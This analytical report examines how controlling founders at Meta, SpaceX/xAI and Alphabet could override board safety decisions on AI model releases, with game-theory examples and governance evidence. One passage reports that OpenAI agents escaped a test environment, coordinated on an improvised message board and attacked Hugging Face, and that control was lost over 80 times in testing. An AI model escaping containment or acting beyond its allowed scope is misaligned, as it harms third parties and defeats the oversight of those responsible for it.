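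A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, welcomed most of the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised this section, pointing out that Google doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well have settled both questions internally, but outsiders can't check, and neither can a shareholder trying to show that the company broke its own rules.

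The unnamed function also has a lot of discretion. When judging the remaining risk from misuse, Google may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a new Gemini model could help with serious cyberattacks, but a rival already sold a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google could conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable if the two models are equivalent, because attackers could use the rival's. But if the rival reasons the same way, each company can justify its release by pointing to the other's.

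The framework also places fewer conditions on development than on release. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google can keep developing it without safeguards against misuse, but it must either protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft or tampering, or judge that its existing security is adequate. Meta's framework, by contrast, requires the company to reduce a critical model's risk to moderate before it continues development.

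Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes no similar commitment to tell Alphabet's directors. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the updated version. These could include a board committee, but Google doesn't specify.

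### What changed from the 2025 versions

The February 2025 version of Google's framework was more specific about who decides. It named three internal bodies that might approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. An "appropriate corporate governance body" had to approve the safety case before general release of a model at a critical level.

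The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the risks it covered and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research. The April 2026 version raised the recommended security for dangerous models to protect against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups, and it added the two lower capability levels. It also gained a section on governance, but it no longer named the three councils, and it replaced the "body", which suggests a committee, with a "function", which could be a department or a single manager.

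### The forum and the councils

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Other reviewers handle the products that use the models. The forum is probably the "governance function" for most releases, but Google doesn't say so in the framework it published two months later. The passage that introduces the forum doesn't list its members or explain what happens if they disagree.

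Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from future systems. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs and which checks projects against Google's AI principles. Both councils bring expertise, but both are part of the laboratory that builds the models.

The AGI Futures Council is the only one of these groups that includes Alphabet directors, who serve on it with senior Google managers. It gives management and the board "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its subjects include technical safety, security and international standards. Google does not describe the council as having power to approve or stop a model.

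The choice of directors for the council also matters, because Page, Brin and Pichai all sit on Alphabet's board. If they were the only directors on the council, no independent director would hear its discussions, although the full board would still receive its recommendations. If Ferguson or Hennessy were a member, an independent director could regularly question the people building the models.

If the Launch Review forum approved a model that some safety staff thought would help somebody make a pathogen, those staff could use the escalation procedures or try to reach a director on the AGI Futures Council. Ferguson's committee could then investigate, and the seven independent directors could order Google to delay the launch. Their order would probably last longer than one at SpaceX, because Alphabet's founders would have to agree with each other and call a vote to remove the directors. The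 process is weaker at the start, because nothing in the framework requires anybody to tell the directors.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders once tried to put the most important decisions about AI beyond Google's control. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010. When Google bought it in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale and obtained a promise that Google wouldn't use their technology for military purposes.

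In 2019 the *Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the agreement gave the ethics board legal control of any AGI that DeepMind built. This would have been a much stronger power than a right to reverse individual releases. But the board met only once, in 2015, with Musk among its members, according to a 2023 *New York Times* report. Google and DeepMind declined for years to disclose who was on it.

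DeepMind's founders then sought a legal structure that would give them more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years. One idea was to adopt the kind of structure nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis told them that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

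The *Journal* presented the decision as part of an effort by Google and other technology companies to tighten their control over AI research. DeepMind was also in a weak position financially. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google offered them and their staff more pay and stock, according to the *New York Times*, and they stayed. They could have resigned, but they couldn't have taken the company with them because Google owned it.

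The 2014 agreement had a similar weakness, because once Google owned DeepMind, the people with the most reason to enforce it worked for Google. Google's commitments on military work also proved easy to change. The company promised in its 2018 AI principles not to build weapons, and removed that promise in February 2025.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which now builds Gemini.

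## What is a board's right to reverse a safety decision worth under founder control?

The boards of Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet can already overrule their managers under ordinary company law. A right to reverse safety decisions, written into a safety framework, would add little to that power, and a controlling founder could still replace the directors who used it. But replacing a board has drawbacks for a founder, so the right could affect which models are released and with what safeguards. The best-known example of such a right is at OpenAI, which has no controlling founder.

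### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI (2023) wrote in the first version of its safety framework that, if necessary, its board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI kept the quoted words in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April.

The sentence allows the board to act but doesn't require it to. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision on each model and accepts any remaining risk. That decision stands unless the board intervenes. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, but management appoints its members and can decide without it.

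The board's access to information changed more than the reversal right did. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without being asked, along with a monthly report on risks and a copy of every case that the advisory group sent to management. The 2025 rules on decision-making contain none of these promises. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI may still send the same papers, but if it doesn't, the committee has to know what to ask for.

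In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework has no reversal clause, though it refers readers to the 2025 rules for details of who approves a model. The omission may matter because, as the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the 2026 framework. It is unclear whether the cross-reference makes the reversal clause in the 2025 rules enforceable.

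The April 2025 text still appears to be in force, though OpenAI said in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the text. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the committee may oversee its decisions about models, which is vaguer than a power to reverse them.

### Who can remove OpenAI's directors

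Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safeguards and halt releases, and the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety decisions. The contract that defines the committee's powers isn't public, and the 2025 framework still describes a single board.

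A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no founder or investor can vote the committee out. However, the two boards are barely separate. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. It found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It also asked whether the Foundation would keep its power over the corporation's directors if OpenAI went public.

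Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for more data had also delayed other models. This is the best public evidence that such a right can work, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which models Kolter meant or how long the delays lasted. Even without a controlling shareholder, a board can't be sure its decisions will hold. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

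### A game with three moves

Suppose that a company with a controlling founder copied OpenAI's sentence into its own framework. A dispute over a dangerous model would then have three moves:

1. The chief executive approves the model.
2. The board reverses the decision or lets it stand.
3. The founder accepts the reversal or replaces the board with directors who will allow the release.

Let *V* be what the release is worth to the founder and *C* what the founder loses by replacing the board. Both include things other than money, such as pride and reputation. Each player chooses by predicting what the next one will do, so solving the game starts with the last move.

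A founder who accepts the reversal gets nothing from the model, while one who replaces the board gets *V* − *C*. The founder therefore replaces the board if *V* is greater than *C*, and otherwise accepts the reversal.

The directors can work out before they vote whether a reversal will hold. If *V* is less than *C*, it will, and directors who think the model is too dangerous should vote for it. If *V* is greater than *C*, the model will be released anyway, and they would lose their seats and gain only a delay and a record of their objection. Some directors would accept that on principle, and others would let the decision stand.

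The chief executive can predict all of this too. If *V* is greater than *C*, the chief executive approves the model. If *V* is less than *C* and the board is likely to object, approval achieves nothing, so the right leads the chief executive to add safeguards or hold the model back even though the board never uses it.

The reversal right therefore puts a burden, *C*, on a founder who overrules the directors, but it doesn't give the board a veto. The right has some value even when the founder is willing to bear that burden, because it can lead to a compromise. If the directors would accept the release with extra safeguards that burden the founder less than *C*, the founder does better by agreeing to them.

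### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares but controls it because those shares carry ten votes each. Releasing a new model would add $10 billion to the company's value, and the founder's share of that is $1 billion. The founder would also pay $0.5 billion for the satisfaction of beating rivals. *V*, the value of the release to the founder, is therefore $1.5 billion.

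Replacing the board would drive away some customers and staff and bring lawsuits, reducing the company's value by $12 billion. The founder would bear $1.2 billion of that loss, plus $0.2 billion in personal losses such as legal bills and a damaged reputation. *C* is therefore $1.4 billion.

The founder replaces the board and ends up $0.1 billion ahead. The company ends up $2 billion worse off, and the outside shareholders bear $1.8 billion of that. A founder with a larger stake would bear more of the loss and might decide differently:

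| Founder's stake | Value of the release to the founder | Cost of replacing the board | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion | Replace the board |
| 15% | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | Indifferent |
| 30% | $3.5 billion | $3.8 billion | Accept the reversal |
| 50% | $5.5 billion | $6.2 billion | Accept the reversal |

Dual-class shares thus weaken the right by giving the founder the votes to replace the board and leaving other shareholders with most of the financial damage. But if replacing the board cut the company's value by $8 billion, less than the release would add, the founder would do it however large their stake.

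A board that would lose a fight with the founder could still obtain safeguards. With a 10% stake, the founder gains only $0.1 billion by fighting. If the directors offered to approve the release in return for safeguards that cost the founder $0.5 billion, the founder would gain $1 billion and should accept.

Real directors would not know *V* or *C* precisely, so they would have to guess how likely the founder was to back down. Suppose they value stopping the release at 10 points, losing their seats at −4 and having objected on the record at 1. A successful reversal is then worth 10 points and a failed one −3, compared with zero for staying silent. They should try if they think the founder has more than a 23% chance of backing down (3/13). If they value losing their seats at −20, the chance must be above about 66% (19/29). Directors who depend on the founder for money, friendship or future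 business have more to lose, so they will need much more confidence before they object.

### Four conditions

Whether a reversal holds also depends on whether the directors learn of the problem in time, how quickly the founder can replace them, whether the company can undo the release and whether the dispute becomes public.

A board can't reverse a decision about a dangerous model if nobody tells it about the model in time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May. California sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of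 its agents more than 80 times during testing.

*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. If the managers didn't understand what was happening, the committee could hardly have reversed their decisions. The attack happened during testing, so a right that covered only releases would not have applied. OpenAI's phrase "a decision" is broad enough to include decisions about testing.

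Directors may also doubt what managers tell them. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, testified that the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. A founder can more easily dismiss a reversal as a mistake if the board based it on poor information.

**Speed of replacement.** A model loses value while its release is delayed, because competitors catch up. Suppose each day of delay costs the founder in the example $20 million, so that the $0.1 billion advantage from replacing the board disappears after five days. The founder would then replace the board if it took one day, but accept the reversal if it took ten. If the advantage were $1 billion, it would take a delay of 50 days to erase it.

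Zuckerberg and Musk can act by written consent in about a day. Page and Brin can't, so they would need a shareholders' meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice. If Alphabet's bylaws let them call a special meeting, the board might hold out for about two weeks. Otherwise, it might hold out until the next annual meeting, perhaps months away.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, though some users may already have misused it. An open-weight release, in which anybody can download the model, is permanent. The directors can stop one only beforehand, while a founder can cancel their order at any time. A founder who expects the directors to object therefore has a reason to release the model before they meet. The founder wouldn't then need to replace them, because they could not reverse the release.

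Much of the harm a founder risks by replacing a board comes from other people's reactions. Customers may leave, staff may resign and regulators may ask questions, but only if they know why the founder replaced the board. A listed company must report that a director has left, but not that the board blocked a model, and the dismissed directors still owe the company confidentiality. The founder could therefore describe the change as routine.

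OpenAI's framework does little to make disputes between a board and a founder public. The company promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major releases, but that promise doesn't cover a model the board has stopped. The public learned of the two delays Kolter described only because he testified about them in court. A director can make a dispute public by resigning over it, but a founder who privately persuades the board to drop its objection avoids publicity.

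### What the clause would do at each company

The table assumes that all the independent directors vote to block a model, that the other directors side with the founder and that everybody attends. On those assumptions, the founder must replace only enough directors to form a new majority.

| | Meta | SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the last move | Mark Zuckerberg | Elon Musk | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
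| Founder's stake | About 13.5% | About 46%, including shares Musk has yet to earn | About 11% of the voting shares between them |
| Directors to replace | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Fastest method | Written consent | Written consent | Shareholders' meeting |
| Must management tell the board about a dangerous model? | Not under the framework | Not under the framework | Not under the framework |

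At Meta, the clause would be most useful for reversing decisions by the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg may not care much about every release Wang approves, and if *V* is small for Zuckerberg, the directors could block the model and expect their decision to hold. They could do the same without a reversal right, but a written procedure would make the block look more like ordinary business and less like an attack on management.

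The clause would be much weaker against a model that Zuckerberg wanted badly. If all eleven other directors opposed him, he would have to find replacements for six of them, but if only seven did, he would have to replace two. He could therefore reduce the number he had to replace by winning over a few directors before the vote.

At SpaceX, Musk would need to replace only two directors. If he replaced Harrison and Nosek, he wouldn't need to fill any audit committee seats, because neither was on the committee when SpaceX listed.

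Musk's large stake, by contrast, gives him more reason to accept a reversal. On the invented figures, a founder with 46% of the company would accept it, while one with Zuckerberg's 13.5% would narrowly choose to replace the board. That result assumes that replacing the board would cost the company $12 billion. It might cost SpaceX less than Meta, because SpaceX's new shareholders bought in knowing that Musk could remove directors. If the loss fell below about $10.7 billion, Musk would replace the board too.

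xAI has a more basic problem, because a board can reverse a decision only if somebody has made one, and xAI's framework doesn't name anybody who does. The directors might not know when a decision had happened or whose it was. Copying OpenAI's sentence would do little unless xAI also recorded each approval and sent it to SpaceX's board.

The clause would be worth most at Alphabet, where Sundar Pichai is chief executive but has almost no votes. Suppose that the Launch Review forum approved a model with Pichai's support and the directors reversed the decision. What happened next would depend on the founders:

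- **Both founders side with the board.** The reversal holds. Pichai can't replace the directors, and they could replace him.
- **The founders disagree.** The founder who wants the release needs about half of everyone else's votes to remove directors. The law counts a majority of all the votes, so shareholders who don't vote effectively support the board. The reversal would probably hold.
- **Both founders want the release.** They can replace the directors, but only at a meeting and after a delay.

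The reversal therefore fails only if both founders think it is worth replacing the board. Brin works on Gemini and might value a release highly. Page has been less involved since he stepped down as chief executive, and he might not want a public fight over a model. But they have run a company together for decades, and if one felt strongly, the other might go along.

OpenAI's wording could also weaken safety at Alphabet. It lets a board reverse any decision and order a different course, so directors could use it to release a model that management had held back. Brin has complained about products that are too protective of their users. If he and Page pressed the board to overrule a cautious decision by the Launch Review forum, a reversal right would give the directors an existing procedure for doing so. A founder who is also chief executive has less need for such a right, because he can usually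 overrule his own staff.

### Is replacing a board too costly for a founder?

A defender of founder control could object that the game makes replacing a board look easier than it is. A founder who fired directors for blocking a dangerous model would face terrible publicity, and few respected people would want their seats. On this view, the founder will almost always back down, so the board's right is close to a veto in practice.

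Some evidence suggests that directors can restrain a founder who has voting control. Conrad Black could have dismissed Hollinger's board by written consent but feared the personal consequences. By mid-September 2026, Zuckerberg and Meta's directors had largely agreed on a compromise over a new class of shares, according to a company filing reported by Mint. The directors leading the talks had discussed resigning. This dispute was separate from the one over the abandoned 2016 plan for non-voting shares. In both cases, though, the directors were in a stronger position because the SEC was pursuing Black and Meta's charter required a board resolution to create the new shares. A founder who wants to release a model may face neither obstacle.

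Other founders and controllers have been less worried about appearances. Shari Redstone changed CBS's bylaws during a public lawsuit, and the merger she wanted still went through. xAI raised $20 billion during the Grok image scandal. Bad publicity hurts a founder only if customers, staff, investors or governments act on it.

The objection also depends on how *V* and *C* change as models become more powerful. The models most likely to be dangerous may also be the most valuable. In the worked example, if the release added $20 billion to the company's value and the replacement cost stayed the same, even a founder who owned half the company would replace the board ($10.5 billion against $6.2 billion). The board's right would then restrain the founder only on minor models.

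The cost of replacing the board might rise too. If the directors had recorded their view that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and the founder released it anyway, future plaintiffs and prosecutors could use that record as evidence. If this doubled the company's loss from replacing the board to $24 billion, the founder with a 10% stake would accept the reversal of the $20 billion release, because the release would gain the founder $2.5 billion and replacing the board would cost $2.6 billion. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on whether the founder believes the warning, because a founder who thinks the directors are wrong will expect no disaster and no lawsuit.

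Outsiders would also struggle to tell from a company's record whether the right was working. There could be no reversals because the founder always backed down and the chief executive had stopped approving models the board disliked, or because the founder never backed down and the directors had stopped trying.

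## Does founder control make safety decisions worse or better?

If a controlling founder can usually prevail over the board, the safety of a company's models depends heavily on the founder's judgment. Legal scholars have long argued about whether founders with voting control make better decisions than managers whom shareholders can replace, but most of that debate concerns money. On safety, critics of founder control are right that nobody can correct a founder who makes a mistake, and defenders are right that control can let a founder give up profit for the public good. The evidence from AI companies is too thin to show which effect is larger.

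### Why critics expect worse decisions

Bebchuk and Kastiel build their case on a short inequality. Let α be the fraction of the company that the founder owns, Δ*V* the value that a decision destroys, and *B* the private benefit the founder gets from it. The decision suits the founder whenever

αΔ*V* < *B*, or equivalently Δ*V* < *B*/α

Besides money, the private benefit can be prestige, a larger company to run, or the satisfaction of a strategy that would "move the world in a direction that he favors". A founder who wants to build human-level AI before anyone else would get this kind of benefit from releasing a model early.

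Suppose a decision gives a founder a private benefit worth $100 million. A founder with 25% of the company will avoid the decision if it costs the company more than $400 million, but a founder with 5% will accept a loss of almost $2 billion. The tolerable loss rises faster as the stake shrinks, from $333 million to $400 million when the stake falls from 30% to 25%, but from $1 billion to $2 billion when it falls from 10% to 5%. By the same formula, the limit is about $740 million for Mark Zuckerberg, who has 13.5% of Meta, and $217 million for Elon Musk, who has 46% of SpaceX. On incentives alone, Musk should be more careful than Zuckerberg with his shareholders' money.

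The critics' other argument applies even to a founder with a large stake. Davis argues that good incentives don't help if the chief executive is inept or misguided, so the system works only if somebody can replace the chief executive. A founder who wrongly believes that a model is safe will release it whether he owns 5% of the company or all of it. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) adds that a founder may pursue a fanciful vision that increases his personal impact but exposes the company to excessive risk.

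In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) predict that because Delaware recently loosened its rules on controllers, controllers will gain new private benefits, public investors will lose even more, and the number of controlled companies will grow over time. These predictions come from theory, and it is too early for much data on them.

### Why defenders expect better ones

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2013) argue that entrepreneurs want control to carry out a plan as they see fit, even if others don't yet believe in it, rather than mainly to take value from other shareholders. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani therefore think the law should protect both minority shareholders and the controller's freedom to pursue the plan.

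A safety delay fits this argument well. Suppose staff find that a profitable new model is too helpful to hackers and ask for six months to fix it. The company would lose customers to rivals during the delay, and investors would not see the benefit, a prevented attack, in the accounts. A hired chief executive who agreed to the delay might face a shareholder revolt, but a founder with 60% of the votes could wait without being outvoted.

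Outside shareholders would not necessarily be more careful than a founder. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* points out that hedge funds earn much of their income from a cut of their investment returns, so they have strong reasons to favour high risks. If a company lost its controlling founder, funds like these might urge it to release a model sooner.

However, the theory covers only some safety decisions. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, a vision is any business strategy that the entrepreneur believes will earn an above-market return. That would include a delay that protects a valuable reputation, but not one that protects strangers at the shareholders' expense. Control also protects a founder who wants to move fast as much as a patient one. Sergey Brin, for example, expressed a vision when he told Gemini staff in a memo that the final race to AGI had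 begun.

### When the harm falls on people who hold no shares

Both arguments are mainly about how a founder treats other shareholders, so they need adjusting when most of the harm falls on outsiders. In the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion, a release that earned $10 billion left shareholders at least $5 billion ahead after expected losses, but the expected damage to everybody was $25 billion.

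Withholding this model would cost a founder who owned the whole company $5 billion. It would cost a founder with Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake only $675 million, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality can therefore also favor safety, because a small stake reduces what a founder loses by acting on any preference at the company's expense, including a preference for not endangering strangers. A hired chief executive with the same preference would have to worry about being replaced.

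If the chance of an attack is 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the shareholders' expected loss rises to $15 billion, so the release costs them $5 billion overall, and the expected damage to everybody is $75 billion. A founder who owns 13.5% of the company and badly wants to beat a rival can release the model anyway, at an expected cost to himself of $675 million. That is the same amount he would give up by holding the model back when the chance of an attack is 0.5%.

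Critics often want founders to own more of the companies they control. A larger stake would discourage founders from releasing models that are bad for shareholders, because they would lose more money themselves. But it would also encourage releases that pay shareholders and endanger everyone else, because founders would gain more from them. In *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs*, Chen and Wittry (2025) ask more generally what happens when aligning managers with shareholders sets the company against society.

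Bebchuk and Kastiel concede in a footnote that majority owners may be too cautious because they have so much invested, and that a founder with a small stake might take risks closer to those that diversified investors want. For investors, that could be an advantage of a small stake. But members of the public would share in the damage from a catastrophe and not in the profits, so they should prefer the more cautious majority owner.

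The argument about correction still holds. Whatever his stake, a founder who misjudges the danger can keep misjudging it, and the directors can at most delay him. The defenders show that a founder can put safety first, which matters, but nothing in their theory gives him a particular reason to do so.

### What the studies of dual-class companies measured

Researchers have mostly tested the critics' theory by comparing companies where insiders' voting power far exceeds their ownership stake with companies where the gap is narrow. Bebchuk and Kastiel review more than a dozen such studies and conclude that wider gaps consistently go with lower company value. They are committed critics, and Bebchuk was an expert witness in the lawsuit over Facebook's plan for non-voting shares, but the studies come from many other researchers.

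In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. They measured value with Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets, adjusted for industry. Value rose with insiders' ownership and fell with their voting power. The results were strongest where insiders had voting control but less than half of the ownership, as the founders do at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX.

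Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same sample to study how these companies lose value. Where the gap between insiders' voting rights and their ownership stakes was wider, chief executives earned more, managers more often made acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value, and investors put a lower value on the company's cash and capital spending. These effects were larger where insiders held at least half the votes. Data like these could capture a founder's overspending on computing power to win a race, but probably not a decision to skip a safety test.

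Studies of lenders bear more directly on safety because lenders, somewhat like the public, share in the losses if a company takes a ruinous gamble but get nothing extra if it pays off. Matthew Billett, Paul Hribar and Yixin Liu examined 111 American dual-class companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that a wider gap between voting control and ownership went with worse credit ratings and higher borrowing costs. Chen Lin and three co-authors studied companies in East Asia and Western Europe and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the gap (a fairly typical difference between companies) went with a 14% to 18% rise in the loan spread, the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate.

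Lenders may expect founders whose voting power far exceeds their ownership stake to take more dangerous risks, although they may also fear that the founder will take money from the company. Lenders can charge higher interest to cover the risk, but people who might catch an engineered disease have no similar way to be compensated for it.

In a study of French listed companies, Sabri Boubaker, Hatem Mansali and Hatem Rjiba concluded that a wide gap between voting power and ownership gives controllers a reason to limit information about their companies, to hide self-serving behaviour. They also found that share prices were more likely to crash at companies with a wider gap. A founder who hides bad financial news might also hide bad safety test results from directors and regulators, but the study did not examine this.

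None of the studies above measured accidents, broken safety rules or injuries to the public. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in their results. Founders might sell shares and keep their votes because they expect their companies to do badly, in which case the wide gap between their votes and their ownership would not be the cause of the poor performance. The American sample behind the two best-known studies ends in 2002, two years before Google listed its shares.

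The effect of founder control may also change as a company ages. Alphabet listed 22 years ago and Meta 14, so both are well past the seven to nine years after which dual-class companies tend to trade at a discount, according to European research cited by Reuters. SpaceX listed in June, but Musk has run it since 2002, so counting from the listing may understate its age. A defender of founder control could reply that advanced AI is a young business even inside an old company, and that a founder's judgement matters again when the business changes this much, though we don't yet have the data to test this.

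### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is the best public example of a controlling founder doing what defenders of founder control say it allows. A delay of several months is expensive for Meta, which is competing hard to catch up with other AI developers, but no outside shareholder could have punished Zuckerberg for it.

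But the reasons he gave were largely commercial. In the full post, which ETV Bharat's Telugu edition reproduces, he argued that people won't use AI agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He described the delay as "clearly the right thing for people and for us". If so, the delay served shareholders as well as the public, and a sensible hired chief executive might have made the same choice. A case where safety costs shareholders more than it saves them would show whether founders decide differently from other managers.

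Liability also loses much of its force when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth, as in the $1 trillion example.

Zuckerberg didn't say what the safety tests found, who proposed the delay or whether anyone at Meta opposed it, and no independent source has confirmed his account. He was also arguing against relying on other companies to slow down first, so he had a reason to present Meta as responsible. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee obtained two delays, so delays aren't unique to founder-controlled companies.

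In the same post, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. If he keeps to this, it may matter more for safety than one delayed launch. But he could change his mind, and Meta's other shareholders couldn't stop him.

### How founder-controlled developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded them from A to F in six areas, including governance and accountability. The table covers the five American developers, and its last column gives the institute's own rating of each company's whistleblowing policy.

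| Developer | Who controls it | Governance | Safety framework | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No controlling founder; a trust chooses a growing number of directors | B | B- | 2.66 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | C | C+ | 2.28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders, through Alphabet | C- | C | 2.01 | 5.6 |
| Meta | One founder | D+ | C- | 1.32 | 4.7 |
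| xAI | One founder, through SpaceX | F | D | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The three founder-controlled developers have the three lowest governance grades. This is the worst possible ranking for founder control, but five companies are too few to give the critics strong support. Even if founder control had no effect on the grades, these three would come last one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five.

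Adding the other four companies makes the pattern less clear. On the institute's scale, where a B is worth 3.0 and an F zero, the governance grades average 1.0 for the founder-controlled developers and 2.5 for Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The Index lists these four only as for-profit companies and doesn't identify who controls them. If none of them has a controlling founder, the average for companies without one falls to 0.95, slightly below the founders' average. If some of them do, both averages change.

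The governance grade is also partly circular, because one of its four indicators is whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. An ordinary company under a founder's control therefore starts at a disadvantage no matter how its founder behaves, so the grade isn't independent proof that such a structure leads to bad decisions.

The other three indicators concern whistleblowing, on which the founder-controlled companies differ widely. Google's policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's. Google and OpenAI also got full marks for giving staff a separate way to report concerns about senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI got zero. Such a channel is important for a board that needs to hear about a dangerous model, but these scores don't track whether a founder controls the company.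 The institute gave zeros wherever it had no information, so some low scores may reflect secrecy more than bad policy. xAI didn't answer its survey this year.

A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent, but they also found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell short of their own policies.

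Changes over time are more informative than a single set of grades, because founder control stayed the same while the grades changed. Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, and Musk controlled xAI before and after SpaceX bought it. Something other than the voting structure must explain most of the change, perhaps the founders' own priorities or the managers they hired. The sample includes only three founder-controlled developers, so a third of the evidence reflects Musk's personal approach to risk.

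The Index also casts doubt on the defenders' claim that control protects companies from market pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some cited what competitors might do. Zuckerberg, Larry Page and Sergey Brin had the votes to ignore that pressure, yet their companies weakened or dropped their pledges just as Anthropic and OpenAI did, which have no controlling founder.

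The grades mostly reflect published policies and public reports, so they are weak evidence of how companies decide whether to release a particular model. Companies with and without founder control have both had safety incidents. Grok, which generated sexualised images, came from a company controlled by one man, and the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

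## What would make a board's check hold against a controlling founder?

A check on a controlling founder holds only if the founder can't remove the people who exercise it. Few of the remedies companies and regulators have tried meet that condition. Most keep directors better informed or make replacing them slower and more embarrassing, and almost all need the founder's consent. Some of Meta's directors already have unusual protection from removal because of a privacy scandal.

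### The privacy committee that the FTC required

In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking a 2012 order by misleading users about who could get their data. Facebook settled for $5 billion, by far the largest penalty the government had won on the FTC's behalf, according to the court's *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal*. The company also accepted changes to its board. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets them out and stays in force until at least 2040.

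Under the order, Facebook had to give new powers to two committees of independent directors. The first, a privacy committee, must meet at least four times a year. Every quarter, managers brief it on new and continuing privacy risks, and it meets the outside assessor who tests the company's privacy programme, partly without managers present. Facebook can't appoint or dismiss the assessor without the committee's approval, and the FTC must also approve the appointment.

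The second committee handles nominations. The board can't nominate anyone for election or put a director on the privacy committee without the nominating committee's recommendation.

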